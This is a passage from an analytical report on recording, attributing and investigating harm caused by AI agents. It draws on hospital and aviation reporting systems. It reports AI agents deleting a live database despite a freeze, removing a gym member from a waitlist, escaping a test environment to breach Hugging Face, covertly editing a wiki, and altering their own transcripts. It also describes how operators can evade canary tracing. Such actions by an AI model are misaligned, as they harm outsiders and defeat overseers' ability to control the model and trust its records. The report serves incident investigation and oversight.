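| No perceptible error had caused it | 12% |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff had relieved the harm | 11% |
| It was not on the hospital's mandatory list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
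| No reason given | 2% |

Administrators at the 34 hospitals with at least one captured event said they told staff to report any harm to a patient, and even circumstances that could lead to harm. Staff still tended to treat an incident report as a report of a medical error, so a narrow official definition was not the main problem. The OECD's definition of an AI incident is similarly broad, but a retailer whose agent has delivered accurate prices all month is unlikely to look for a way to report an incident.

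Looking for errors directly accounts for only 12 of the 62 percentage points, or 24 if expected side effects are included. Administrators, not the staff themselves, gave these reasons about two years after the events. Some hospitals may also have failed to find or hand over existing reports, in which case the true capture rate was somewhat higher than 14 percent.

Whether staff reported an event seems to have depended heavily on what kind of event it was. They reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and is a familiar risk of a procedure that staff may have performed correctly. The Replit deletion resembles a fall, while a gradual slowdown of a supplier's API resembles an infection.

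Staff reported only 2 of even the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. If staff had reported every event of the kinds they usually reported, the systems would still have captured just 38 percent of events.

Legal reporting requirements also missed most harm. In a companion study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* estimated that 12 percent of harmful events met a state's requirements for reporting, but that hospitals had reported only 1 percent of events. In most cases, the hospital's internal system had not identified the event. A law that requires companies to report harm by agents could have the same problem if their staff see only completed tasks.

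The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured 35 percent of 266 harmful events and missed 49 percent, with the rest unclear. Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, and recording another 18 percent was not standard practice. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of these omissions to narrow definitions of harm, and recommends a shared classification that federal agencies have not yet put in place.

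The rise from 14 to 35 percent is encouraging, but it does not show that staff had become better at reporting, because the later study also counted events found through other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54 percent) or monitoring patients in real time (40 percent). Both methods can reveal harm that bedside staff had not thought to report.

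## What should an incident record contain?

Inspectors found so much unreported harm in US hospitals partly because they counted every injury caused by care, whether or not anyone had made an error. Researchers could search AI incidents the same way if each record listed the harm separately from whether anything had failed. Most existing classifications combine the two.

### One case in four classifications

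Suppose again that a retailer's agent checks a supplier's prices many times a second. It stays within the supplier's terms but slows the API for other customers. Someone labeling this incident could use any of four published schemes and would get a different kind of answer from each.

MIT's causal taxonomy supplies the "intent" label on the AIID's pages. It also covers entity (whether a person or an AI system caused the harm) and timing (whether the harm arose before or after deployment). A coder would probably label the retailer's case AI, unintentional and post-deployment, the same as the Replit deletion. If the retailer had expected the slowdown, another coder could reasonably choose "intentional". MIT's incident tracker also lists possible causes for each case, but the same model produces them from the same reports as its other labels.

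The AI Incident Database (AIID) has an optional taxonomy of causes, Goals, Methods, and Failures, which includes what the system was meant to do. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, which the taxonomy attributes to "distributional bias". For the retailer's agent, a coder could enter price monitoring as the goal and a language model with API access as the method. The failure would be harder to code because the system had no technical fault.

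Ezell and colleagues' own framework is more detailed and sorts causes into three groups. System factors include training, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors cover the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are flaws in how an agent observes, understands, decides or acts, and Ezell and colleagues define them by the agent's "failure to perform the intended task". In their causal chain, system and contextual factors lead to a cognitive error, the last step before the incident.

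A harmful success may involve no cognitive error. If the retailer would have objected to slowing the supplier's service, a coder could pick "misinterpretation of user or developer intentions" from the framework's list of decision-making errors. If the retailer did not care, the agent performed the intended task, and the coder could record only a contextual factor, such as a vague instruction, or a system factor, such as code that set no limit on requests. Those factors are still useful to record because each suggests a remedy, which is what Ezell and colleagues want the categories to help people find. But an investigator who expects a cognitive error in every incident might invent one here or decide that no incident occurred.

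The price-monitoring agent is Chocron and colleagues' example, and their scheme comes closest to having a category for it. They separate benign from malicious operators and divide unintentional harm by whether its source is the agent, the operator or the environment. The price-monitoring agent falls under the operator, along with overbroad mandates such as "resolve all complaints". That group suits cases where the principal was careless, but it also includes implementation faults, such as an agent that retries a request without end, so it mixes obedience with bugs. Coders also have to know what the operator wanted, and they may not know who the operator is.

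The retailer's case therefore fits somewhere in each scheme, but a researcher could not use any of them to find the cases in which an agent followed its instructions.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to classify hundreds of agent incidents from their database records, so they have good evidence about what such records leave out. They started with all 3,754 records in two databases on 17 June 2026, 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from the AIID. Using both widened their coverage, since only six incidents appeared in both databases in a subset of 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title.

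They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records with an "agentic" tag, and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. Two of the researchers then read the linked sources and excluded 255 records:

- 135 in which the subject was not an agent by their definition, such as a speculative system or a marketing claim;
- 52 in which the agent had not caused an actual failure or harm;
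- 68 in which the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

The remaining 695 incidents are only part of the full set. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that qualified. At that rate, the search missed nearly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all those that qualified. All 23 fitted the existing categories, which suggests that the categories cover published cases well.

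The researchers developed the categories by describing what had gone wrong in 200 randomly selected incidents, grouping similar descriptions and revising the groups over more than sixteen rounds. This produced 12 failure modes in three stages. An incident can have more than one mode. The last column of the table counts incidents with high autonomy, in which the agent took the lead while the user delegated, approved or watched.

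| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role: people do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance: people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility: users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
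| | Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected: an error affects later actions or people before anyone notices | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention: people see the failure but have no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 |
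| | Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair: the people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift: the agent's behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority: permissions for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
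| | Unhealthy dependency: users come to rely on the agent emotionally or for judgement | 54 | 5 |

Two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for behavioural drift to 0.93 for unclear agent role, and was 0.95 for autonomy. The scores are high, but both researchers had helped write the definitions, so outsiders would probably agree less often. Some scores also depend on very few cases. If the modes were spread evenly, only about eight of the 139 incidents would have involved "no effective repair".

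Boundary violation is the largest mode, with 261 incidents, or 38 percent. Autonomy was low in 170 of them, including one in which an image generator lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she had asked for a more professional headshot. The 38 percent is therefore not the share of cases in which agents exceeded their authority.

The standard for this mode is also what the user *understood* they had delegated, which is close to what the principal meant. If the retailer would have objected to the slowdown, a coder could classify the case as a boundary violation. If the retailer was indifferent, the agent did not go beyond what the retailer had in mind, and none of the 12 modes clearly fits. "No effective repair" might apply if the supplier's customers could not recover their losses, but that mode describes what happened after the harm.

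Wang and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example of insufficient control and the gym waitlist as an example of no effective repair. Both labels are reasonable and help a designer see what people could have done about the harm, but they do not show whether the agent was following its instructions.

### What the records leave out

According to Wang and colleagues, neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records:

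- how autonomously the agent was running;
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm;
- whether there was a checkpoint at which a person had to approve an action;
- whether anyone could undo the outcome;
- who bore the harm.

The claim is too strong for two of these, harmed parties and autonomy. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a field for harmed parties. For the gym case, it lists the member who lost a place on the waitlist, but also gym members in general, users of online booking systems, users of AI agents and users of OpenClaw. The list doesn't show that one person lost something and the others were at most exposed to a risk. Kumar and colleagues note that the AIID's optional CSET taxonomy includes a judgement about autonomy. The OECD monitor, which Wang and colleagues did not use, can also show an "autonomy level". But it gave what sounds like the highest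 level, "high-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)", to the systems that recommend content on Meta's social media platforms, so the label doesn't distinguish agents from other software.

The missing fields matter because they describe the agent's setup, which a deployer can change. OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had only asked it to find some. A version that could only report what it found would have returned a list. The level of autonomy may also matter. In the table, 54 of the 60 incidents in which people saw a failure but could not stop it in time involved high autonomy. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common such failures are, because the counts reflect what journalists published.

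A database that added all five fields might still not show whether an agent had obeyed, because none of them records the instruction or the limits of the principal's authority.

### A minimal record

The record below is this reference's own, and no database uses it. It combines the fields that Wang and colleagues identify as missing with those an editor would need to recognise cases where an agent followed its instructions and caused harm.

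| Entry | What the coder writes |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The exact words, including any standing orders or prohibitions. If only a paraphrase exists, the coder marks it as one |
| Action | What the agent did and, where known, how many actions followed the last human input and whether any of them needed approval |
| Authorised scope | What the principal was entitled to delegate and did delegate, and the contract, terms or policy that set the limits |
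| Yardsticks | Whether the agent met each of the three: the letter of the instruction, what the principal meant, and the principal's authority |
| Who benefited | Anyone who gained from the action, including the principal |
| Who was harmed | Each party that suffered a loss, and what the loss was. Parties that were only at risk go in a separate list |
| Foreseeability | Who could have expected the harm beforehand, and from what information |
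| Reversibility | Whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether anyone did |
| Evidence | A source for each entry above, and whether that source is first-hand |

Coders must be able to answer "unknown" in every entry. Otherwise they would have to guess, and someone who knows that a database vanished but not what the agent's instructions were will probably guess that the agent malfunctioned. The record must also distinguish "unknown" from "no". Kumar and colleagues already do this for safeguards in the Agent Incident Registry (AIR). If a source does not mention a safeguard, they record it as unknown rather than absent.

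At first, many entries would be unknown. AIR's field for tool access, for example, is still unknown in every record. But empty entries have some use, because editors can count them and ask companies for the facts that are missing most often.

Coders record who benefited because the principal's account of what the instruction meant needs more checking if the principal gained from the action. The entry is not an accusation. Most accidents look predictable afterwards, so coders judging foreseeability should name the information that was available at the time, such as an earlier complaint or a published limit on queries.

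### The coding questions

The order of the questions matters, because the harm should be on record before anyone discusses whose fault it was.

1. Did someone suffer a loss, or nearly suffer one? If not, the case may be a hazard, but it is not an incident.
2. Did the agent's own action lead to the loss? If a person acted on the agent's advice, the case belongs elsewhere.
3. Was the agent acting on its principal's instructions? If it was acting on an attacker's, the event is an attack.
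4. Would an ordinary reader say that the agent did what the instruction asked? If not, the event is a malfunction.
5. Was each harmful action within the authorised scope? If not, the agent went beyond its authority, and the case counts as malicious use if the principal sought the harm.
6. What did the principal probably mean, who benefited, who could have foreseen the harm, and could anyone undo it?

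An event is a harmful success only if the answers to questions 4 and 5 are both "yes". Coders should answer question 5 even after a "no" to question 4, since an agent can both break an instruction and exceed its authority. The answers to question 6 describe the case but do not change its category.

Questions 4 and 5 can each be answered "yes", "no" or "unknown". Two "yes" answers confirm a harmful success, and a "no" to either question rules it out. Any other combination leaves it possible. A database can therefore publish a range instead of counting only confirmed cases, which would treat every unknown as a "no". If 100 records include 4 confirmed cases and 30 more possible ones, the share of harmful successes in that database is between 4 and 34 percent.

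Kumar and colleagues used a similar method for debatable labels. They judged that the agent itself had acted in 380 AIR records, and 33 percent of those involved realized harm. Reclassifying the debatable records to make that share as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27 to 42 percent.

### Three cases

The table applies the questions to the Replit deletion, Anthropic's visa applications and the Melbourne gym waitlist.

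| | Replit deletion | Visa applications | Gym waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Make no changes during the freeze | Unknown | A question about moving up the waitlist; exact words unknown |
| Action | Deleted the live database | Submitted 20 incomplete applications on the real website | Removed another member from the waitlist |
| Letter of the instruction | Not met | Unknown | Disputed |
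| What the principal meant | Not met | Probably not met | Probably not met |
| Authority | Exceeded | Exceeded | Exceeded |
| Who benefited | Nobody | Nobody known | Probably Andrew Bird, by one place |
| Who was harmed | Jason Lemkin | The State Department, slightly if at all | The member who lost the place |
| Foreseeability | Yes, since the freeze was there to prevent changes | Probably, since the agents had live internet access | Disputed |
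| Reversibility | Yes, a rollback worked | Probably, since nobody had processed the applications | The agent reported that it could not restore the place |
| Category | Malfunction | Beyond its authority; incident or near miss | Beyond its authority |

None of the three cases is a harmful success, because each agent exceeded its authority. The record is still useful because it shows that the cases fall outside the category for different reasons. The Replit agent disobeyed an order. In the other two cases, coders can rule out a harmful success without knowing whether the agent followed the instruction.

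By contrast, the retailer's agent is a harmful success if the supplier's terms set no limit on queries. If nobody has checked the terms, the answer to question 5 is "unknown" and the case is only a possible harmful success.

### Where two coders could disagree

Coders could disagree about all three cases, for different reasons.

Two coders recording the Replit deletion would probably disagree about whether it was reversible. Someone who relied on the OECD monitor's summary would record the loss as permanent, while someone who read The Register would know that the rollback worked. The coders could resolve this by reading the same sources.

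The visa applications are harder because the accounts suggest different answers to question 4. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that the agents were "acting on their own", which sounds like a "no". IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026) places the events during testing, and Cross reports that practice environments had failed to load. If an agent was told to complete a visa form and found only the real one, it might have followed its instruction literally. None of these accounts gives the wording of the instruction, so the best answer is "unknown".

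Coders might also disagree about whether the visa applications caused any harm, since the department had processed none of them. One coder could count the time officials spent on the matter as a small loss and classify the case as an incident, while another could call it a near miss. A written rule on whether staff time counts as harm would prevent this disagreement without any further facts about the case.

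The gym case involves both kinds of problem. In Schneier's account, Bird only asked a question, but Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a request to move him up the waitlist and adds that "the agent went further". Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes ABC News, which describes the removal as something the agent "was not asked to do". The AIID's short description leaves out the exchange. A coder who read only the OECD summary could easily conclude that the agent was following an order.

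Even coders who read everything might disagree about foreseeability. By the time Bird asked about the waitlist, the agent had already reported a way to book classes weeks earlier than the gym allowed, so he knew the booking software had a serious weakness. But few people would expect a question to make a stranger lose a place. Bird asked the agent to reverse the removal, and ABC News describes him as shocked, which suggests that he had not expected it, but whether he should have is a matter of judgement.

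### How to test agreement

A fair test needs two coders who did not write the questions. They would receive the same sources and work separately. Unlike AIR's second reviewer, they would not see anyone else's labels.

Simple percentages are misleading when a category is rare. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

where P is the share of cases on which the coders agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 incidents as harmful successes, but only 2 of those incidents are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each marked 5 incidents at random would agree on 90.5 percent on average, so kappa is only 0.37. If they shared 4 of their 5 choices, agreement would rise to just 98 percent, but kappa would rise to 0.79.

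A random sample would contain too few harmful successes for a useful test, so the organisers should choose a mix, perhaps 30 apparent harmful successes, 30 malfunctions and 30 attacks. Kappa depends on this mix, so the result would not apply directly to a whole database. They should also calculate kappa separately for each question, because coders may agree well on reversibility but badly on authority, and a single score for the final category would hide that.

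Running the test twice would also help, once with a pair of coders who read only the database summaries and once with a pair who read the original sources. If the second pair agrees much more often, the summaries need more detail. If the coders in each pair disagree about equally often, the questions need clearer wording.

### An admission threshold

A sceptic could object that a category for harm by agents that follow their instructions has no clear limit. An agent that books the last room in a hotel disappoints the next guest, and one that negotiates a lower price costs the seller money. People also cause harm with ordinary software that works correctly, such as spreadsheets. If editors recorded every such event, the useful records would be hard to find.

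The objection is right about the definition on its own, which requires only that the result harmed someone. Editors need an additional threshold. The one proposed here, also a synthesis, would admit a harmful success only if all of these are true:

- a source documents a specific loss to an identifiable person or group, of a kind that the OECD definition covers;
- the agent itself took the action that caused the loss;
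- the agent chose a step that contributed to the loss, and the instruction had left that step open;
- the loss went beyond losing out under rules that the harmed party had accepted.

The condition that the agent chose a step separates agents from ordinary software. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed a fixed rule, so it made no important choices. The retailer's agent was told to check prices "continuously" and chose to check them many times a second. If the retailer had set that rate itself, the supplier would have been harmed just as much. But the incident would then fit better in a general database of software incidents, because it would be about the retailer's settings rather than how agents fill gaps in their instructions.

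The condition about accepted rules excludes the hotel guest and the seller, who took part in an ordinary market. It applies less clearly to a gym agent that books every class in the first second the rules allow. The other members accepted first come, first served, but probably with human competitors in mind. Editors could file such a case as an "issue" in the AIID until someone shows that the rule no longer works.

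This threshold is stricter than the AIID's current practice in at least one respect. The DisMech case meets the condition about choosing a step, because the agent chose a task meant for beginners. But a newcomer's lost chance to practise is hardly an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, and only a generous reading would call it harm to a community. Editors who wanted to keep such cases could accept smaller losses while keeping the other conditions.

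When many agents cause harm together, the editor should create one record for the incident, list what is known of their instructions, and apply the threshold to their combined effect. For example, if 20,000 agents each check a public website once a minute and bring it down, no single agent caused an identifiable loss, so a coder who assessed each agent separately would reject every case.

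## Who would notice the harm, and what evidence would show its cause?

An editor can apply a threshold only to harm that somebody has noticed. When an agent causes harm by following its instructions, its principal has no reason to complain, and the people it harms may not know that an agent was involved. For example, a supplier whose API slows down sees heavy traffic, which could also come from an ordinary script or a rush of customers.

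Automated monitoring may not detect the harm either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A price-monitoring agent that stays within the supplier's terms may show none of these. A monitor could then flag it only if someone had added a different kind of check, such as a limit on how many requests an agent sends to any one outside service.

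### What each party can see

Several parties might notice the harm, but each sees only part of the event. One organisation can appear in two rows of the table, as the supplier does when it both runs the API and loses sales.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The person or organisation harmed | The loss, such as a missed sale or a lost place on a waitlist | Whether an agent caused it, and whose agent it was |
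| The service on which the agent acted | Requests, accounts, network addresses and times | The instruction, the model and the principal |
| The deployer's auditors | The instruction, the permissions and the agent's actions | Effects on outsiders, unless the service returns an error or someone complains |
| The developer's monitoring team | The text going into and out of the model, and the customer's account | What the agent's software does with the model's output |

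The developer may see only a small part of what happened. Suppose the retailer's agent writes a short script to check prices and leaves it running. The developer's logs would record the model writing the script, but none of the millions of queries the script then sent.

Even a well-equipped service can struggle to find out whose agent it is dealing with. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They carried out about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, correctly attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system. But the company did not know which model powered the agents, or whether it was a hosted model or one the attackers could run themselves,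 according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). OpenAI had taken at least a week to realise this.

Those agents were plainly misbehaving, and Hugging Face had staff looking for intruders. A supplier with a slow API has less reason to investigate and probably fewer people to do it.

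The DseWiki takeover took longer to come to light. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, and that roughly half of their accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Moderators began deleting the pages in June. Two researchers found the edits in late August by searching the open web, and the public learned of the connection to OpenAI only in September. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the researchers had no tip-off and no access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had not told the public. Researchers searching the web would be unlikely to find the retailer's agent, because requests for prices leave no public edits.

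The deployer is in the best position to notice a harmful success, because it has both the instruction and the record of actions. But its auditors are likely to start with failed runs and complaints. Reviews of patients' records uncovered much of the harm that hospitals detected, and a deployer could review a random sample of completed runs. If 1 completed run in 1,000 harmed someone, auditors would have to review about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such run. They could find cases faster by starting with the agents that send the most requests to a single outside service. Either way, they would have to check how each run affected other people, not just whether it finished.

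### What investigators would need

Once someone notices the harm, investigators need evidence of its cause, and Ezell and colleagues ask for three kinds. Activity logs record the inputs and outputs of each part of an agent, including its instructions, the web pages it reads, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation describes how the developer built and changed the system, and investigators may also need access to the system itself. Tool information covers the browsers, APIs and accounts the agent used.

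Much of this material is sensitive, so they separate what an incident report should contain from what developers and deployers should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Kind of evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and the code around it, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
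| System documentation and access | Links to public documents, the exact model and system version, and non-sensitive settings | Details of training and testing, a history of changes and, where the severity justifies it, secure access to the model and the code around it |
| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it lets an agent do, and what access it requires | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

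The agent's exact version matters because investigators may want to run it again. For example, they could run the same version 100 times in a simulated environment with the retailer's instruction to check prices "continuously", then another 100 times with that word changed to "every ten minutes". If only the original wording led to floods of queries, they would have strong evidence that the instruction contributed to the harm.

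Public information rarely allows this kind of test. When Ezell and colleagues analysed the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise that commands hidden in an email were malicious, or had recognised this and complied anyway. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts wanted to know what prompts and incentives OpenAI had given its agents. Arnold and Llerena point out that US state incident-reporting laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, which would not answer that question.

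### Telling obedience from a misreading

Three causes could produce the same flood of queries. The agent may have followed a careless instruction or misread a sensible one, or the code that carries out the model's requests may have malfunctioned. The table gives invented examples of log entries that could appear in each case.

| Evidence | Followed the instruction | Misread the instruction | Code malfunctioned |
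|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's instruction | "Check continuously" | "Check every ten minutes" | "Check every ten minutes" |
| Agent's written reasoning | Treats ten checks a second as continuous | Plans ten checks a second | Plans one check every ten minutes |
| Model's output | Requests ten checks a second | Requests ten checks a second | Requests one check every ten minutes |
| Log of the surrounding code | Sends what the model requested | Sends what the model requested | Repeats each request thousands of times |

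The model's output looks the same in the first two columns, so investigators need the retailer's exact words to tell whether the agent obeyed them or misread them. Ezell and colleagues link users' prompts to problems in an agent's context or task, but not to its errors of understanding or judgement. That separation is too strict here, because investigators must see an instruction to show that an agent misread it.

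Error messages are also useful evidence. Suppose the supplier's API returned a warning that it was receiving too many requests. If the warning reached the model, the agent carried on despite having information that should have made it slow down. If the surrounding code discarded the warning and tried again, the model never received it. In either case, the retailer's staff may not have seen the warning.

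A model's written reasoning can help explain its choices, but investigators shouldn't rely on it alone, because it does not always reflect how the model chose an action. It may also become less useful. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of new models, many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

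Some of the evidence will not be in the agent's logs. To judge the retailer's authority, investigators would need a copy of the supplier's terms in force that day, and the agent may never have read those terms.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Anyone requesting these logs must first know whose agent it was. Chocron and colleagues call this problem agent attribution. The affected service has a record of the traffic and the company hosting the model has a record of the account, but neither can match the two records without help.

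Their solution uses a "canary", a distinctive marker that an investigator plants where the agent will read it. It works as follows:

1. The affected party reports the agent to an authorised body, such as a platform's abuse team or a law enforcement agency.
2. That body plants a canary in text the agent is about to read, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It sends the canary and a narrow time window to the companies that host models.
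4. Each company searches its own logs for sessions in which the canary reached the model, and identifies the account. The company can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result on for investigation.

In the retailer's case, the supplier could add a fictitious product named with a random code. The agent keeps returning to the same API, so it would soon download the entry. Its software would probably pass the entry to the model, because the retailer asked for every change. If a script only stored the prices in a file, the code would never reach the model and the search would find nothing.

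In Chocron and colleagues' tests, searches for exact codes recovered every reference code they had planted in conversations and every random identifier they had planted in the responses of test servers. Ordinary processing can remove a code before it reaches the model, for instance when software summarises a web page. But when another language model extracted the text first, the best-placed codes still reached the model more than 60 percent of the time.

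A malicious operator could defeat exact codes by rewriting everything the agent reads. For such cases, the investigator can use properties of the content instead, such as a caller's mood combined with a topic and a way of speaking. Each property is common, so the host looks for sessions that contain several of the chosen ones. These are some of the results when nobody tried to evade the search and the investigator had planted five properties:

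| Material | Properties required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web pages | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious problem at scale. If a host had 50,000 unmarked sessions active during the time window, a false-match rate of 2.0 percent would produce 1,000 wrong matches and at most one right one. A second round with newly chosen properties could reduce the wrong matches to about 20 if errors in the two rounds were independent, but the chance of finding the right session in both rounds would fall to about 74 percent. Chocron and colleagues intend the result as a ranked list for people to review, which is sensible because such a match is not enough to accuse anyone.

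Operators who know the method can also make it less effective. When an adversary rewrote every property an investigator might have chosen, the share of marked conversations found fell from 96.4 to 19.2 percent. A retailer who only wants fresh prices has no reason to do this, so harmful successes are mostly the easier cases, in which an exact code should be enough.

The tests used synthetic conversations, archived web pages and purpose-built hacking exercises, not the live logs of a large AI company. The method identifies only an account, which might belong to a business that runs agents for thousands of customers. That business would have to search its own records for the principal.

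Timing is also a difficulty, because Wikimedia publicly linked its May outage to OpenAI's agents only in October, when it was too late to plant a canary. But Chocron and colleagues' definition of an exact canary includes any sufficiently long piece of text that is unique within the time window. A service that routinely put a random code in every response might therefore be able to trace an agent afterwards, if the code had reached the model and the host still had the log.

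IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* suggests instead that agents interacting with critical infrastructure carry persistent identifiers that others can verify. A service could then record the identifier with each request, without planting anything or asking a host to search its customers' sessions. But a retailer's price checks would hardly count as interacting with critical infrastructure, so the proposal would have to be much broader to help the supplier.

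### Agents that no developer can watch

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. There is then no host through which to trace the harm, and the developer receives neither the instructions nor the outputs. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, summarise a memo they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University in response to New York's new AI law. They argue that open-weight models make it harder for developers to observe incidents, so reporting should cover the whole supply chain.

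There is good reason to look beyond the model's developer, because the supply chain for a locally run agent could also include the makers of the agent software, the person running it and the services it uses. Only the person running the agent is likely to have the full log, if the software keeps one. A service would still have its own traffic records, so a reporting system should accept reports based on those records alone.

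Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. That suggests how widely agents have spread, but not how many run entirely on local models. Many open-weight models run on commercial hosts, which can keep logs just as the developer of a closed model can. The evidence can also be split between the model's developer and the agent's user. In the Melbourne gym case, Anthropic would have received the model's inputs, while Andrew Bird's own installation would have held the details of what the agent software did.

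Makers of agent software could have it keep a local log by default and let users choose whether to share the log after an incident. Ezell and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing it to the way many software packages already ask users for diagnostic information. But users who suspect they have harmed someone may well refuse to share the log.

### The costs of keeping evidence

People give agents medical questions, business plans and passwords, so a complete activity log can reveal more about them than the incident it helps explain. Redaction protects their privacy but can also remove evidence. In the retailer's case, an editor could delete the company and product names without losing anything important, but would have to keep the word "continuously". Tracing also reduces privacy. Chocron and colleagues keep the search inside the host, so the investigator never sees unrelated sessions,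 but the host still has to scan them.

Trade secrets are another reason to limit access, since the code around a model may be proprietary and developers rarely want competitors to see how they trained it. But if only a few investigators can see the evidence, everyone else has to trust them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes such an arrangement after the Hugging Face breach. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They considered the exercise an excellent precedent. David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted by Nolan, objected that such access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion. Both views are reasonable, since the investigators learned far more than outsiders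 could have, but only with OpenAI's permission. They also found that agents had altered small parts of some transcripts, which is a good reason to keep a copy of the logs where agents cannot reach it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI and employs two of the three investigators, wants outside experts to be able to run the models, interview staff and search training data after serious incidents. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Nobody will spend that long on a small case such as a slow price API, so it might be enough to ask the deployer for the exact instruction, the model version, the number of requests, who or what set the rate, and any warnings the API returned.

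Those facts are available only if someone has kept them, but storage costs money, and privacy policies often require companies to delete data quickly. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have no data retained. An agent that causes harm by following its instructions may not violate any usage policy, so its logs would be among the first to be deleted. With a 30-day limit, the logs of an incident like the Wikidata outage would be gone months before anyone publicly suggested that an agent was responsible.

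Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs for a default period, extend it when an incident needs investigation, and set a longer period from the start for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. Price monitoring probably wouldn't qualify as risky, so the developer would keep its logs past the default period only if someone complained before it ended. Even if the supplier complained on the first day, the developer would not know which customer's logs to keep until someone had traced the agent.

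## How does confidential reporting work in aviation, and would it suit AI agents?

Companies that run AI agents can keep what they learn from an incident to themselves, as US airlines could in the early 1970s. The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to change that in aviation. It lets people report mistakes and hazards confidentially to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

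### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, bad weather forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles Airport, near Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach when they were 44 nautical miles from the airport at 7,000 feet, and gave no altitude limit. The FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* quotes the captain's response, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom." The aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

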